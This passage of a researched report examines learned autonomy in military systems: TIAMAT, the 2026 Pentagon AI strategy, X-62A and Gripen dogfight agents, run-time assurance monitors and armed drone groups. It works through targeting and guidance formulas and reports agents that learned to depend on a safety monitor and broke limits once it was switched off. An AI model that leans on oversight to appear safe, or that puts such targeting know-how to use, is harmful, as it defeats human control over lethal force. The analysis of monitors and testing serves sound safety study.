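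One challenge tests how well robot dogs understand their surroundings. For the simulated round, teams receive several basic simulators and sample scenarios in advance. At the event, they get unfamiliar indoor and outdoor environments, a sample instruction, and one hour to explore and adapt. Their system then receives a new instruction for each environment, and the organisers grade the result. For the real round, the organisers plan to use the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, at an undisclosed location, where teams have eight hours to practise on the terrain.

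The other challenge uses self-driving racing cars and focuses on planning and precise control at high speed, where the tyres may grip the track differently than in the policy's training.

The organisers want a single system that adapts, and discourage teams from bringing several ready-made ones to switch between. The likely scoring measures include how long the robot takes to adapt and to choose an action, and how accurately it finds things. One measure grades how close the robot's answer is in meaning to what the instruction asked for, for example if it finds a mug instead of a wine glass. Accepting a near match is reasonable in a search exercise, but a weapon that did so could attack a bus instead of a troop carrier. The list of measures is provisional, but none of them covers unsafe behaviour or how much the robot's behaviour changed during adaptation.

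No competition results are public, although the first phase was under way by March 2025 and should have ended by September 2026 if it kept to schedule. The main account of the programme, by Velasquez and three researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, presents a vision rather than an independent assessment. University drones trained in simulation have flown without further training, but mostly in conditions that researchers had measured beforehand. It is not yet known whether a policy can reliably adapt to an unfamiliar place within a day.

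### The January 2026 strategy and Ender's Foundry

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has since made speed a general policy. In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single accountable leader, must report progress monthly and has six months to produce a first demonstration (Department of War, 2026).

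The Ender's Foundry project is meant to speed up simulation and what Hegseth calls "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". He doesn't define these terms. Presumably, in the first loop developers try a design in the simulator, change it and try again. In the second, they presumably use recordings from exercises or combat to correct the simulator, and send tactics that work in it to military units. In a sister project, Swarm Forge, elite units try out new ways of fighting. The name Ender's Foundry appears to come from the 1985 novel *Ender's Game*, whose hero thinks he is practising in a computer simulation until he discovers that he has been piloting real ships, as RealClearPolicy's *AI in an Age of Humanity* (2026) recounts.

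The fullest public description of Ender's Foundry comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he told a House subcommittee in May that his office had launched all seven projects. He described Ender's Foundry as an advanced simulation environment for developing new tactics and improving how people and machines work together. It uses data from live exercises, and DARPA is a partner. Stanley did not mention TIAMAT or give a budget, contractor or completion date.

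The six-month deadline passed in July 2026, apparently without a public demonstration of Ender's Foundry. Some of the work may be secret, since the strategy has a classified annex. The department has been more open about Agent Network, a project that uses AI to turn intelligence into options for commanders. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the June launch came with promises of rigorous testing and human authority over targeting decisions.

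Spending on conventional simulation is better documented. DARPA's 2023 announcement used AFSIM, an Air Force simulation program, to illustrate training that takes months or years. USAspending, the federal spending database, records a contract of up to $85 million for AFSIM, signed in December 2025. Three companies share the work, which runs to February 2030, and the government committed only about $1 million when it awarded the contract, according to Defense Daily's *Contract Award*. The contract has no stated link to Ender's Foundry.

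A Marine Corps tournament shows another way to look for tactics in simulation. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes online wargames with drone swarms and carrier groups, planned for December 2026 to April 2027. The AI opponent, from a company called Strategy Robot, uses game theory to adapt during play. Such an opponent would be a much harder test for a learned tactic than the fixed pursuit formula that Sandia's evading drones learned to beat. But in the tournament people will play against the AI, and Harper reports no plan to load the resulting tactics onto drones.

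### How combat data returns to training

Ukraine already trains its image-recognition models on images from the front, and the United States is building a similar system. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon analyses training and combat footage to identify enemy equipment and coordinate large drone swarms. He also described plans for computing centres of three sizes. The largest would train the biggest models on national collections of classified data. Regional centres would adjust models to local conditions, such as the equipment in use in the Pacific, and portable units would analyse drone footage in places with no network connection.

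In *Synthetic and federated training*, Thomas (2026) reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield. Synthetic training fills gaps in real data with computer-generated examples. If a unit has only a few photographs of a new decoy, engineers can generate thousands of images of it in different light and weather.

In federated training, each unit trains its own copy of a model and shares only the changed network settings. The recordings stay with the unit, which keeps sensitive images off the network and can save bandwidth. In the standard method, a central computer then averages the copies:

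$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the settings from unit $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total for all $K$ units. Suppose one unit has 100 images of a vehicle with new camouflage, and nine others have 1,100 images each of the old camouflage. The first unit's copy gets only 1% of the weight, so the shared model learns little about the new camouflage. Engineers could give that unit more weight, but an enemy who deceived that unit's cameras with decoys would have more influence over everyone's model.

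Combat footage can train a recogniser directly once people have labelled it. Training a tactic this way is much harder, because a recording shows what happened when a drone turned left, not what would have happened if it had turned right. It is more practical to use the recordings to correct the simulator's model of the enemy, then train the tactic in the simulator.

Lost drones can distort that correction. If an air-defence crew shoots down 40 of 100 drones, and only ten of those 40 transmit a usable recording, the recordings cover 70 flights with ten losses, a loss rate of 14% instead of 40%. Engineers can correct the rate because they know how many drones failed to return. But they may not know what destroyed the other 30, so the new simulator may lack the threat the swarm most needs to practise against.

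### Testing a policy that changes overnight

If a policy can be retrained within a day, the version in use may differ from the one tested last month. The old results may still be a fair guide after a small change, but only testing the new version can confirm that, and a thorough test may take longer than the retraining.

A team that spends all eight hours of its practice time on ten-minute test runs completes 48 runs. Even if none reveals a dangerous fault, the true fault rate could be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 fault-free runs, which would take 50 hours, or more than two of the Air Force's planning windows. Simulated tests are much faster, but they can miss what the training simulator left out.

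TIAMAT's competitions suggest a partial solution, which is to test the retraining procedure as well as each policy. A procedure that has produced safe policies in nearly all of several hundred unfamiliar environments will probably do so in the next one too, if it resembles the others. In war, however, the enemy has good reason to make conditions differ from those tested.

Developers can also keep some limits outside the part that they retrain. The University of California, Berkeley, team proposes combining reinforcement learning with control barrier functions, which restrict how fast a robot can approach a forbidden state:

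$$\dot h(x)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the robot's state, $h(x)$ is its remaining safety margin, such as the distance to a boundary, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which that margin changes. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, a robot 10 metres from the boundary can approach it at up to 5 metres per second, and a robot 2 metres away can approach at up to 1 metre per second. Software can enforce this limit whatever the policy does, so testers don't have to start again after every retraining. Enforcing the limit still depends on knowing the robot's position and how it moves. This method suits boundaries on a map far better than a rule such as "do not mistake a farmer for a soldier", which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

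There is a serious argument for speed, however, because old test results go out of date even when the policy stays the same. Suppose a recogniser mislabelled 2% of vehicles last month, but the enemy's new camouflage has raised that to 15%. A retrained version that mislabels 4% in a hurried test is probably better for both civilians and the soldiers who depend on it, but a rule requiring a month of tests before every update would keep the old version in use.

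Hegseth's strategy goes further than this argument supports. He writes in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment presumably means how closely a system does what people intend. He offers no evidence for this, and applies it equally to office software and to weapons, where a slow update can lead to lost battles but a bad one can kill the wrong people.

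The strategy requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in testing and certification, among other areas, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. This could mean removing delays from testing while keeping the tests, but the incentives favour speed. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth gave Stanley's office 30 days to define measures of how fast each project deploys AI. The strategy also calls for measures of usage, mission impact and objectivity, but none specifically of safety.

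Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticises the strategy for not mentioning ethical use. The strategy requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" but does not expressly cancel the Pentagon's stated preference for human control, so commanders may interpret their obligations differently. *Business of Military AI*, from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that the Pentagon has also sharply cut weapons testing and the assessment of civilian harm. US weapons rules require new tests after significant changes, so frequent retraining calls for more testers. With fewer testers, either updates will have to wait or commanders will have to use retrained policies that nobody has properly tested.

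## Learned air-combat agents flown on crewed fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has updated learned combat software and flown the new version within hours, but with a test pilot aboard who could take over. Fighter programmes like this are the best-documented cases of a learned combat behaviour moving from a simulator to a full-size military aircraft. They are not swarms, because in each of the flights below, one agent (a trained policy and the software around it) flew one aircraft and did not coordinate with any other. The flights still show how much testing and supervision the move from simulator to aircraft took, even in good conditions.

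### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

In 2019, DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which used dogfights (close-range air combat) to test whether pilots could come to trust an AI agent. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights (The Washington Times, 2024). The agent was far from ready for a real aircraft because its training had left out pilots' safety rules.

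The agents flew on the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four developers put their agents on the aircraft in December 2022. DARPA had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft, but skipped it and saved a year or more. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, all against simulated opponents. DARPA's ACE programme shared these flights with the laboratory's own programme for long-range combat.

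ACE had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with head-on passes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air and says testing continued in 2024.

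Neither DARPA nor the Air Force would say who won the dogfights. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but did not make clear whether he meant real flights. The flights are therefore good evidence that a learned agent can fly a dogfight safely under supervision, but weak evidence of how well it fights.

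### What changed between flights

The ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This number is a poor measure of how much the agents' behaviour changed, because retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour without any change to the code, and many of the changed lines may have been in the conventional software around the network.

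Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's team could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the four developers, describes engineers refining the agents between flights.

DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems in the first flights, only "some differences" from the simulations, which he did not describe. According to Shield AI, its test pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively when it tried to use its gun, which made the fights difficult to fly in real aircraft. They suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance from the target. Engineers added this limit to the training, and the company says that precision and safety improved immediately.

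Extensive training had not prevented the fault. Shield AI's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of improving opponents, a form of self-play. To qualify for live flight, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of offensive fights and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. Shield AI also measured how smoothly the agent flew and how accurately it used its gun, but these tests did not reveal the problem, which pilots noticed in flight. The company sells this software, so it has an interest in presenting the fault as solved. DARPA has not published a list of faults to compare with the company's account.

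### What a safety pilot can stop

Safety pilots flew aboard the X-62A and could take control at any time. DefenseScoop reports that they did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights with the crewed F-16. Shield AI's "knock-it-off" criteria also required the jet to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The company aimed for "near-zero" safety violations.

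The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes much of the speed of testing to the aircraft's safety trip system, a separate safeguard that stays the same when the agent changes. The system reduces the testing a new agent needs before it flies, but only for dangers that the system covers.

A safety pilot has very little time to intervene if the agent fails to turn away in a head-on pass. If 1,200 miles per hour was the combined speed of the two aircraft, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Kendall puts the reaction time of the best pilots at a few tenths of a second, which leaves well under a second to notice the failure and steer clear. The testers made this acceptable by building up to head-on passes gradually and keeping the aircraft well apart.

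Kendall argued that people can watch what the AI does in combat, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". If he is right, a safety pilot can protect the aircraft during tests but cannot correct an agent's tactics in battle without giving up the speed that makes the agent attractive. Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024, as Hatch and Kozaitis recount in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

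Oversight also depends on the pilot's attention. A pilot who trusts the agent too little will take over needlessly, and one who trusts it too much may react late. ACE studied this in L-29 training jets, using cockpit sensors to record physical responses that could indicate whether pilots trusted the AI. The long-term plan is for the pilot to manage the wider battle while the agent flies, which would leave less attention for supervising it.

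### Centaur and the flights since 2025

In Europe, the defence company Helsing trained an agent called Centaur by reinforcement learning and flew it on the Gripen E, an operational fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. Centaur made three flights over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025, less than six months after the project began. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur can acquire decades of simulated combat experience in 24 hours.

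Centaur flew practice combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fight with long-range missiles and rely on sensors to find each other. It manoeuvred the aircraft using data from the onboard sensors and, in Saab's (2025) words, "cued the pilot to fire". The learned part therefore covered both the flying and the timing of the shot, while the pilot decided whether to fire. But a pilot who cannot see the target has to judge the cue largely from the same sensor data that produced it.

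In the third and most demanding flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D while the testers varied the starting distance and speed, according to a Swedish-language release from Saab (2025). They also switched off the data from the command system to see whether Centaur could work without it, which is a useful test for any weapon that might face jamming. Both companies were promoting a product and neither published a score, so Helsing's claim of "human-level capabilities" is hard to assess.

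Several newer programmes have followed:

- Lockheed Martin flew an agent on the X-62A that had learned to evade missiles in billions of simulated missions. The Aviationist (2026) reports more than 100 test points, meaning separate test conditions rather than flights, and software updates within hours. Students at the Test Pilot School also gave feedback on software that monitors how closely the agent's behaviour in flight matches the simulation.
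- In July 2026 an agent flew a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit under a programme called VENOM. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, according to DARPA (2026). DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes months of ground tests before the first flight.
- Saab announced on 3 November 2026 that it had flown its own agent on a Gripen E, as RBC-Ukraine's *Saab протестувала власні ШІ-агенти в керуванні винищувачем Gripen E* reports. The agent trained in what Saab calls its AI Fighter Pilot Academy, a set of simulators and evaluation tools that, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*, the company can reuse for other tasks and aircraft.

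AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and developers want to move on to harder uses. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects operational testing or use of its agents within months. Helsing plans to put Centaur on the CA-1 Europa, an autonomous combat aircraft, according to *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing* (Taylor, 2026). DARPA will use the VENOM jets to develop agents for long-range combat between groups of aircraft, which would bring this work much closer to swarms.

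### Run-time assurance and an altitude floor

An aircraft without a pilot aboard needs some other way to stop a dangerous action. Run-time assurance does this with two pieces of conventional software. A monitor predicts where the policy's next action will take the aircraft, and a simple backup controller takes over if the prediction is unsafe. In its most basic form, the rule is

$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } S\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

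where $u$ is the command that reaches the aircraft. The safe set $S$ contains only states from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft within its limits. Being above the altitude floor is not enough, since no manoeuvre can save an aircraft that is 10 metres above the floor in a steep dive.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the floor is at 3,000 metres and the policy is diving at an angle of 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. The aircraft loses 100 metres of height every second. The backup controller levels the wings and pulls up at 4 g, four times the force of gravity. With constant speed and an immediate response, the height lost in the pull-up is

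$$\Delta H=\frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\approx 178\text{ metres}$$

where $V$ is the speed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $n$ the pull-up force in g and $\gamma$ the angle of the dive. If the monitor checks once a second, it makes these decisions:

| Height now | Height after another second of diving | Lowest point if the backup pulls up then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 m | 3,300 m | 3,122 m | The policy keeps control |
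| 3,300 m | 3,200 m | 3,022 m | The policy keeps control |
| 3,200 m | 3,100 m | 2,922 m | The backup takes over now |

The backup starts its pull-up at 3,200 metres and levels out at 3,022, just above the 3,000-metre floor. The same check works for any retrained version, but it needs an accurate model of the aircraft. If the real aircraft takes one second longer to respond than the model predicts, it will drop another 100 metres and end up 78 metres below the floor.

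The X-62A has flown a more gradual version of this method. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on five flights in September 2024. Their software blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{policy}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,m)}$$

Here $m$ is the safety margin that would remain if the backup took over now, and $\beta$ sets how early the software begins to intervene. In the invented example, $m$ is 222 metres at a height of 3,400 metres. If $\beta$ is 0.01 per metre, $\lambda$ is about 0.11, so a policy command of 1 g produces about 1.3 g. If the margin shrinks to 22 metres, the same command produces about 3.4 g.

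In the real tests, a human pilot took the place of the policy and tried to break the limits. He could not push the jet below a floor of 18,700 feet or above a ceiling of 22,700 feet. When he tried to fly through a geofence, a virtual wall, the software turned the aircraft to fly alongside it. All 14 test scenarios succeeded, although the aircraft exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g because its controls responded less simply than the model assumed. The jet also bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits as the pilot and the software pushed in opposite directions.

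A pilot trying to break the limits is a severe test, but he could only try attacks he thought of, whereas a policy trained with the monitor running can practise against it millions of times.

### How a monitor changes what the policy learns

Developers can add the monitor after training or run it during training. Running it during training prevents crashes but also hides the consequences of bad actions. If the policy commands a dive and the backup pulls up, the simulated aircraft survives and continues to earn reward. The training algorithm may then credit that reward to the dive, because the dive was the action the policy chose.

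Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, examined this by training 880 agents (the lead author is not the colonel who told the drone story). In one task, a simulated spacecraft had to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that fell as it came closer, much like the limit that the fighter pilots suggested to Shield AI. The researchers tested each trained agent with the monitor on and then off. These are results for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation and one type of monitor:

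| Task and training | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions, no penalty for interventions | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, with a penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, no penalty for interventions | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, with a penalty | 89% | 92% |

The agents in the first row had come to depend on the monitor. Penalizing them each time the monitor intervened reduced this dependence but did not always remove it. In the same comparison, agents balancing a pendulum, an easier task, showed no dependence. Results also varied between agents trained the same way from different random starting points, so a developer can't assume that a training method that worked once will work again.

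A test that counts only completed missions can miss this problem. With another type of monitor, agents trained without a penalty docked about as often with the monitor off (83%) as with it on (85%). But with it off, they broke the safety limits at about 155 time steps per run, compared with about one for agents trained with a penalty.

Hamilton and colleagues got their most consistent results by training without a monitor and penalising safety violations directly. This is practical in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage. Among agents trained with a monitor, those penalised for its interventions did best. Surprisingly, agents did badly when the backup's actions were recorded as the policy's own choices, perhaps because they then explored too few alternatives.

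*Learning When to Act* (2026), a study of policies that also choose how long to wait between commands, provides evidence in favour of monitors. Without the monitor and its penalty, one measure of how far a quadrotor strayed from its target state rose from 2.33 to 6.99. The policy also had to issue commands more often, every 0.22 seconds instead of every 0.28. Because the study removed both together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

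Given these findings, a policy trained with a monitor may behave much worse than it did in tests if engineers later loosen the monitor's limits or a sensor fault disables it. Developers should test with the monitor off as well as on, and count the monitor's interventions as well as crashes.

### What carries over to a swarm

Limits on height and position carry over best to swarms. Singletary and colleagues describe a quadrotor that used the same method to stop from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a geofence. Each drone in a swarm could enforce such a limit by itself, but if jamming shifts its position estimate by 50 metres, the fence will shift by the same distance.

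Cheap airframes make the prediction harder. Engineers know the F-16 very well, and using a simplified model of it still led to small violations. Mass-produced drones vary more, so their monitors need wider margins, which restrict what the policy can do. But a drone crash at an empty test range kills nobody, so testers can let more faults continue without intervening and learn from them.

An operator on the ground can't fully replace a safety pilot. The pilot can take over without a radio link, and Shield AI's test pilots noticed awkward flying that the company's scores had not shown. One person in charge of 50 drones can't watch each that closely, and jamming may block every command. An automatic monitor can perform the emergency stop in the pilot's place, but it won't detect a clumsy or suspicious tactic that breaks no limit.

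Interaction between drones is a harder problem because one drone's safe manoeuvre can endanger another. On the X-62A, the backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. If a tight formation reached a geofence and every drone made this turn, the leaders would fly back towards those behind them. Each drone's monitor would therefore have to predict the actions of its neighbours' policies and backup controllers. Singletary and colleagues list avoiding other aircraft as future work.

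A rare failure becomes more likely as more drones fly. If a monitor fails on one flight in 1,000, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a launch of 200 drones is 18%. But monitors on drones that run the same software may not fail independently, because a situation that the designers left out of the model could cause every monitor to fail at once.

Rules about targets are the hardest to transfer. The Pentagon says the ACE team trained and tested its agents for compliance with ethical requirements, including weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Software can check much of this from positions and angles. In the dogfights, however, the agent had one known opponent and never had to work out whether an aircraft was hostile or civilian. There is also no live shot in any published account of these flights, so the flights provide little evidence about the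 human judgment over force that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires.

Height above a floor is easy to calculate, but there is no formula for how close a drone is to attacking a civilian vehicle. A second image recogniser could act as the monitor, but it would also be learned and might make the same mistakes as the first. The backup action is easy to define, since the weapon can hold fire, but this is possible only before the drone fires or, if the drone is itself the warhead, while it can still turn away.

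## Live strike tests and combat use of drone groups

The learned fighter agents flew with safety pilots and fired no weapons in any published account. Small armed drones are much closer to use, and some groups of them are already in combat. Less of their behaviour is learned than their publicity suggests, and most of the learned part appears to be object recognition. One American system is a clear exception because it uses large trained models to plan its missions.

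Most of the evidence comes from the makers, who explain what their operators do in some detail but seldom what they trained.

### Three armed drones under one operator

On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator sent three small drones against three separate targets. The drones struck simultaneously, with live warheads designed to pierce heavy armour. They ran Nemyx, coordination software from the defence company Auterion. According to Auterion (2026), the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, and the software then navigated, kept the drones in formation, prevented collisions and guided each drone in the last stretch of flight.

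Auterion does not specify which of these functions it trained. The last is the most likely, since the system uses computer vision to guide a drone to a target the operator has selected, according to Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield*. The coordination appears to be programmed. The Polish technology site Chip.pl reports that Nemyx runs as an application on every drone, and that the drones exchange messages and organise their attacks by set priorities.

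Software can coordinate even a simultaneous strike without being trained. Suppose three drones are 600, 900 and 1,200 metres from their targets and can fly at up to 20 metres per second. The furthest needs 60 seconds, so the software slows the other two to 10 and 15 metres per second, and all three arrive together.

In one simulated attack during an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, the operator found four light vehicles on the screen and marked them with a feature called Pixel Lock. The drones then flew to the vehicles and attacked without further input, Auterion reports. The soldiers had trained for two hours and needed no piloting experience. Janes reports that Nemyx ran on 20 drones in Hawaii, and in Munich the next month on ten drones from three manufacturers.

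The Florida test is good evidence that one person can direct three armed drones at once, but weak evidence of reliability, because Auterion does not say how many attempts were made. The company calls the setting "contested" but does not mention any jamming. Accounts also differ on who ran the test. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reports that service members conducted it, whereas Auterion says they observed it. If the operator was an Auterion employee, the result would be a poorer guide to how soldiers would perform.

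Auterion presents the test as a preview of the Pentagon's Swarm Forge project. Hegseth had ordered the project only four days earlier, so preparations for the test almost certainly began before Swarm Forge existed.

### A formula that ranks targets

In the Swedish strike of January 2026, a single drone ranked the threats it found and attacked an armoured engineering vehicle. The drone was an ALMA, a cheap loitering munition (a weapon that searches from the air before it attacks) that BAE Systems Bofors had presented as a concept that month, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up*.

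A person pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that people had also set limits on the drone's choices, including a map they had drawn. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. That leaves about two minutes for the approach and attack. Amir notes that BAE's release doesn't mention the strike. The public account therefore relies heavily on Scaleout, the company that supplied the AI.

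Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the software in unusual detail. It describes a flight with a different airframe, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration, so the strike may have differed in some respects. The learned part is a small neural network, YOLOv8 Nano, that finds vehicles in the camera image and labels them as missile launchers, command vehicles or radar vehicles. Conventional software then does the rest, beginning with the distance to the vehicle:

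$$Z=\frac{fH}{h}$$

Here $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $H$ the vehicle's real height and $h$ its height in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 3 metres high that appears 10 pixels high is 300 metres away. The drone has no depth sensor, so it has to look up the real height from the label the network gives the vehicle. If the learned network mistakes a 3-metre-high truck for a 4-metre-high launcher, the programmed formula gives a distance of 400 metres instead of 300.

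Scaleout reports that estimates from single images were off by 0.5–5%, and that averaging many of them, weighted by confidence, cut the error to 1–2 metres. Averaging reduces random errors but would not correct a wrong label that recurs in every image.

A weighted formula then ranks the targets. Scaleout does not publish it, but mentions the type of vehicle, the number of sightings and the network's confidence. A simple version would be

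$$S=w_T\,T+w_C\,C+w_N\,N$$

where $T$ is the value people assign to that type of vehicle, $C$ the confidence, $N$ a score for repeated sightings, and each $w$ a weight. With invented figures:

| | Launcher, glimpsed twice | Radar vehicle, seen clearly 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the type, $T$ | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Confidence, $C$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sightings, $N$ | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Score with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
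| Score with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The first set of weights sends the drone to the radar vehicle and the second sends it to the launcher, for which the network's confidence is low. Whoever sets the weights decides how much uncertainty to accept for a chance to hit a valuable target. A commander could read and change that decision before launch, unlike a learned tactic.

To close in, the drone uses a PID controller, a standard method that predates machine learning by decades:

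$$u=K_p\,e+K_i\int e\,dt+K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The error $e$ is how far the target lies from where the drone is heading, and $u$ is the steering command. The first term turns the drone towards the target, the second corrects a steady drift such as a crosswind, and the third damps the turn so the drone does not overshoot. The loop runs 30 to 50 times a second. Recognition takes about 30 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 60 centimetres.

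The drone selected its own target using a learned recogniser and a written formula, and nothing in Scaleout's account suggests a learned tactic. The company sees swarms as the next step. Its drones can already share lists of detections. This would let several drones divide up a search, but it would also pass one drone's wrong label to the others.

### Swarmer's drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have used drones in combat that coordinate with each other through software from the company Swarmer. To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a reprint of a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical attack on a Russian trench. An operator gives three drones a zone to search. A reconnaissance drone maps a route for two others that carry small bombs, and the drones decide among themselves when to release the bombs and which drone will do it. If one runs out of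 battery, the others adapt.

This behaviour meets the strict definition of swarming because each drone adjusts to what the others do, which is not true of most of what companies sell as swarming. The published accounts do not show whether the drones learned any of this behaviour through training. A programmer could instead write a rule that sends the bomber with the fuller battery first and the other one if the first misses.

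It is less clear when the human orders the attack. According to the report, the operator also gives the drones "the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that the operator orders the attack after the drones find a position, so a person approves each target. It could also mean that the operator gives the order beforehand and the drones attack whatever position they find, which would make the system an autonomous weapon. Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, which fits the first reading better, but the company has an interest in saying so.

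A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times, first to lay mines and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. He normally flies three drones at a time, though other units have flown up to eight, and Swarmer has tested 25. Each mission takes three people instead of nine.

Swarmer cites a much larger figure, more than 100,000 combat missions since 2023, in the text for its March 2026 share offering, which Renaissance Capital reproduces. These are missions by drones that carried Swarmer's operating system "at varying degrees of autonomy". Nothing indicates how many involved drones working together, so the officer's figure is more useful for judging swarms.

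The officer also recalled a stage when the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. If each of $n$ drones sends a separate update to every other, one round takes $n(n-1)$ messages, which is 6 for three drones, 56 for eight and 600 for 25. The swarm of more than 100 drones that Swarmer was preparing to test would need at least 10,100. Engineers can sharply reduce the number of messages by broadcasting each update once or only to nearby drones, but then some drones will have older or less complete information.

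### Large models that plan the attack

Scout AI, a Californian start-up, uses learned software for planning. In a demonstration in central California, an off-road vehicle drove to a waypoint and released drones, one of which flew into an empty truck and exploded. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, reports that a model with more than 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) planned the mission and sent orders to models with about 10 billion on the vehicle and the drones. The smaller models then instructed the software that drives and flies the machines. By comparison, the swarm policy that Batra and colleagues loaded onto real Crazyflies had about a thousand parameters.

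Scout AI retrains general-purpose models, of the kind behind chatbots, for mission planning and perception. A trained model therefore produces the plan, but neither Jacobs nor the company describes a group tactic that emerged from trial and error in a simulator. The main system, Fury, reads each machine's documentation and writes instructions in the format the machine accepts. Scout AI (2026) stresses that Fury leaves the existing conventional flight controllers unmodified.

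Scout AI says Fury submits its plan to the commander and waits for approval before executing it. Jacobs reports that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. Both can be true, because the commander approved the plan before the mission and nobody needed to act during it. How much the commander decided depends on what the plan contained. A plan to destroy a particular truck at a known position leaves little for the models to decide, but under a plan to find and destroy a truck, the models choose the target. Fury also adjusts the plan as the situation changes, so the mission that ends in a strike may differ from the one the commander approved.

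Passing orders from model to model adds chances for misunderstanding. If each of three models interpreted its task correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right on about 86% of missions. Because the instructions are structured, an ordinary program could check them as a safeguard and block, for example, any order to detonate outside the approved area. Scout AI relies on Fury to enforce such limits and does not mention a separate check that would still work if Fury's models went wrong.

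Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said such experiments are necessary for the United States to stay competitive, but that it is hard to verify that the models behave reliably and securely. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but testers will still have to find the remaining ones in a system that can write a different plan for every mission. Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy.

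### One operator with many platforms

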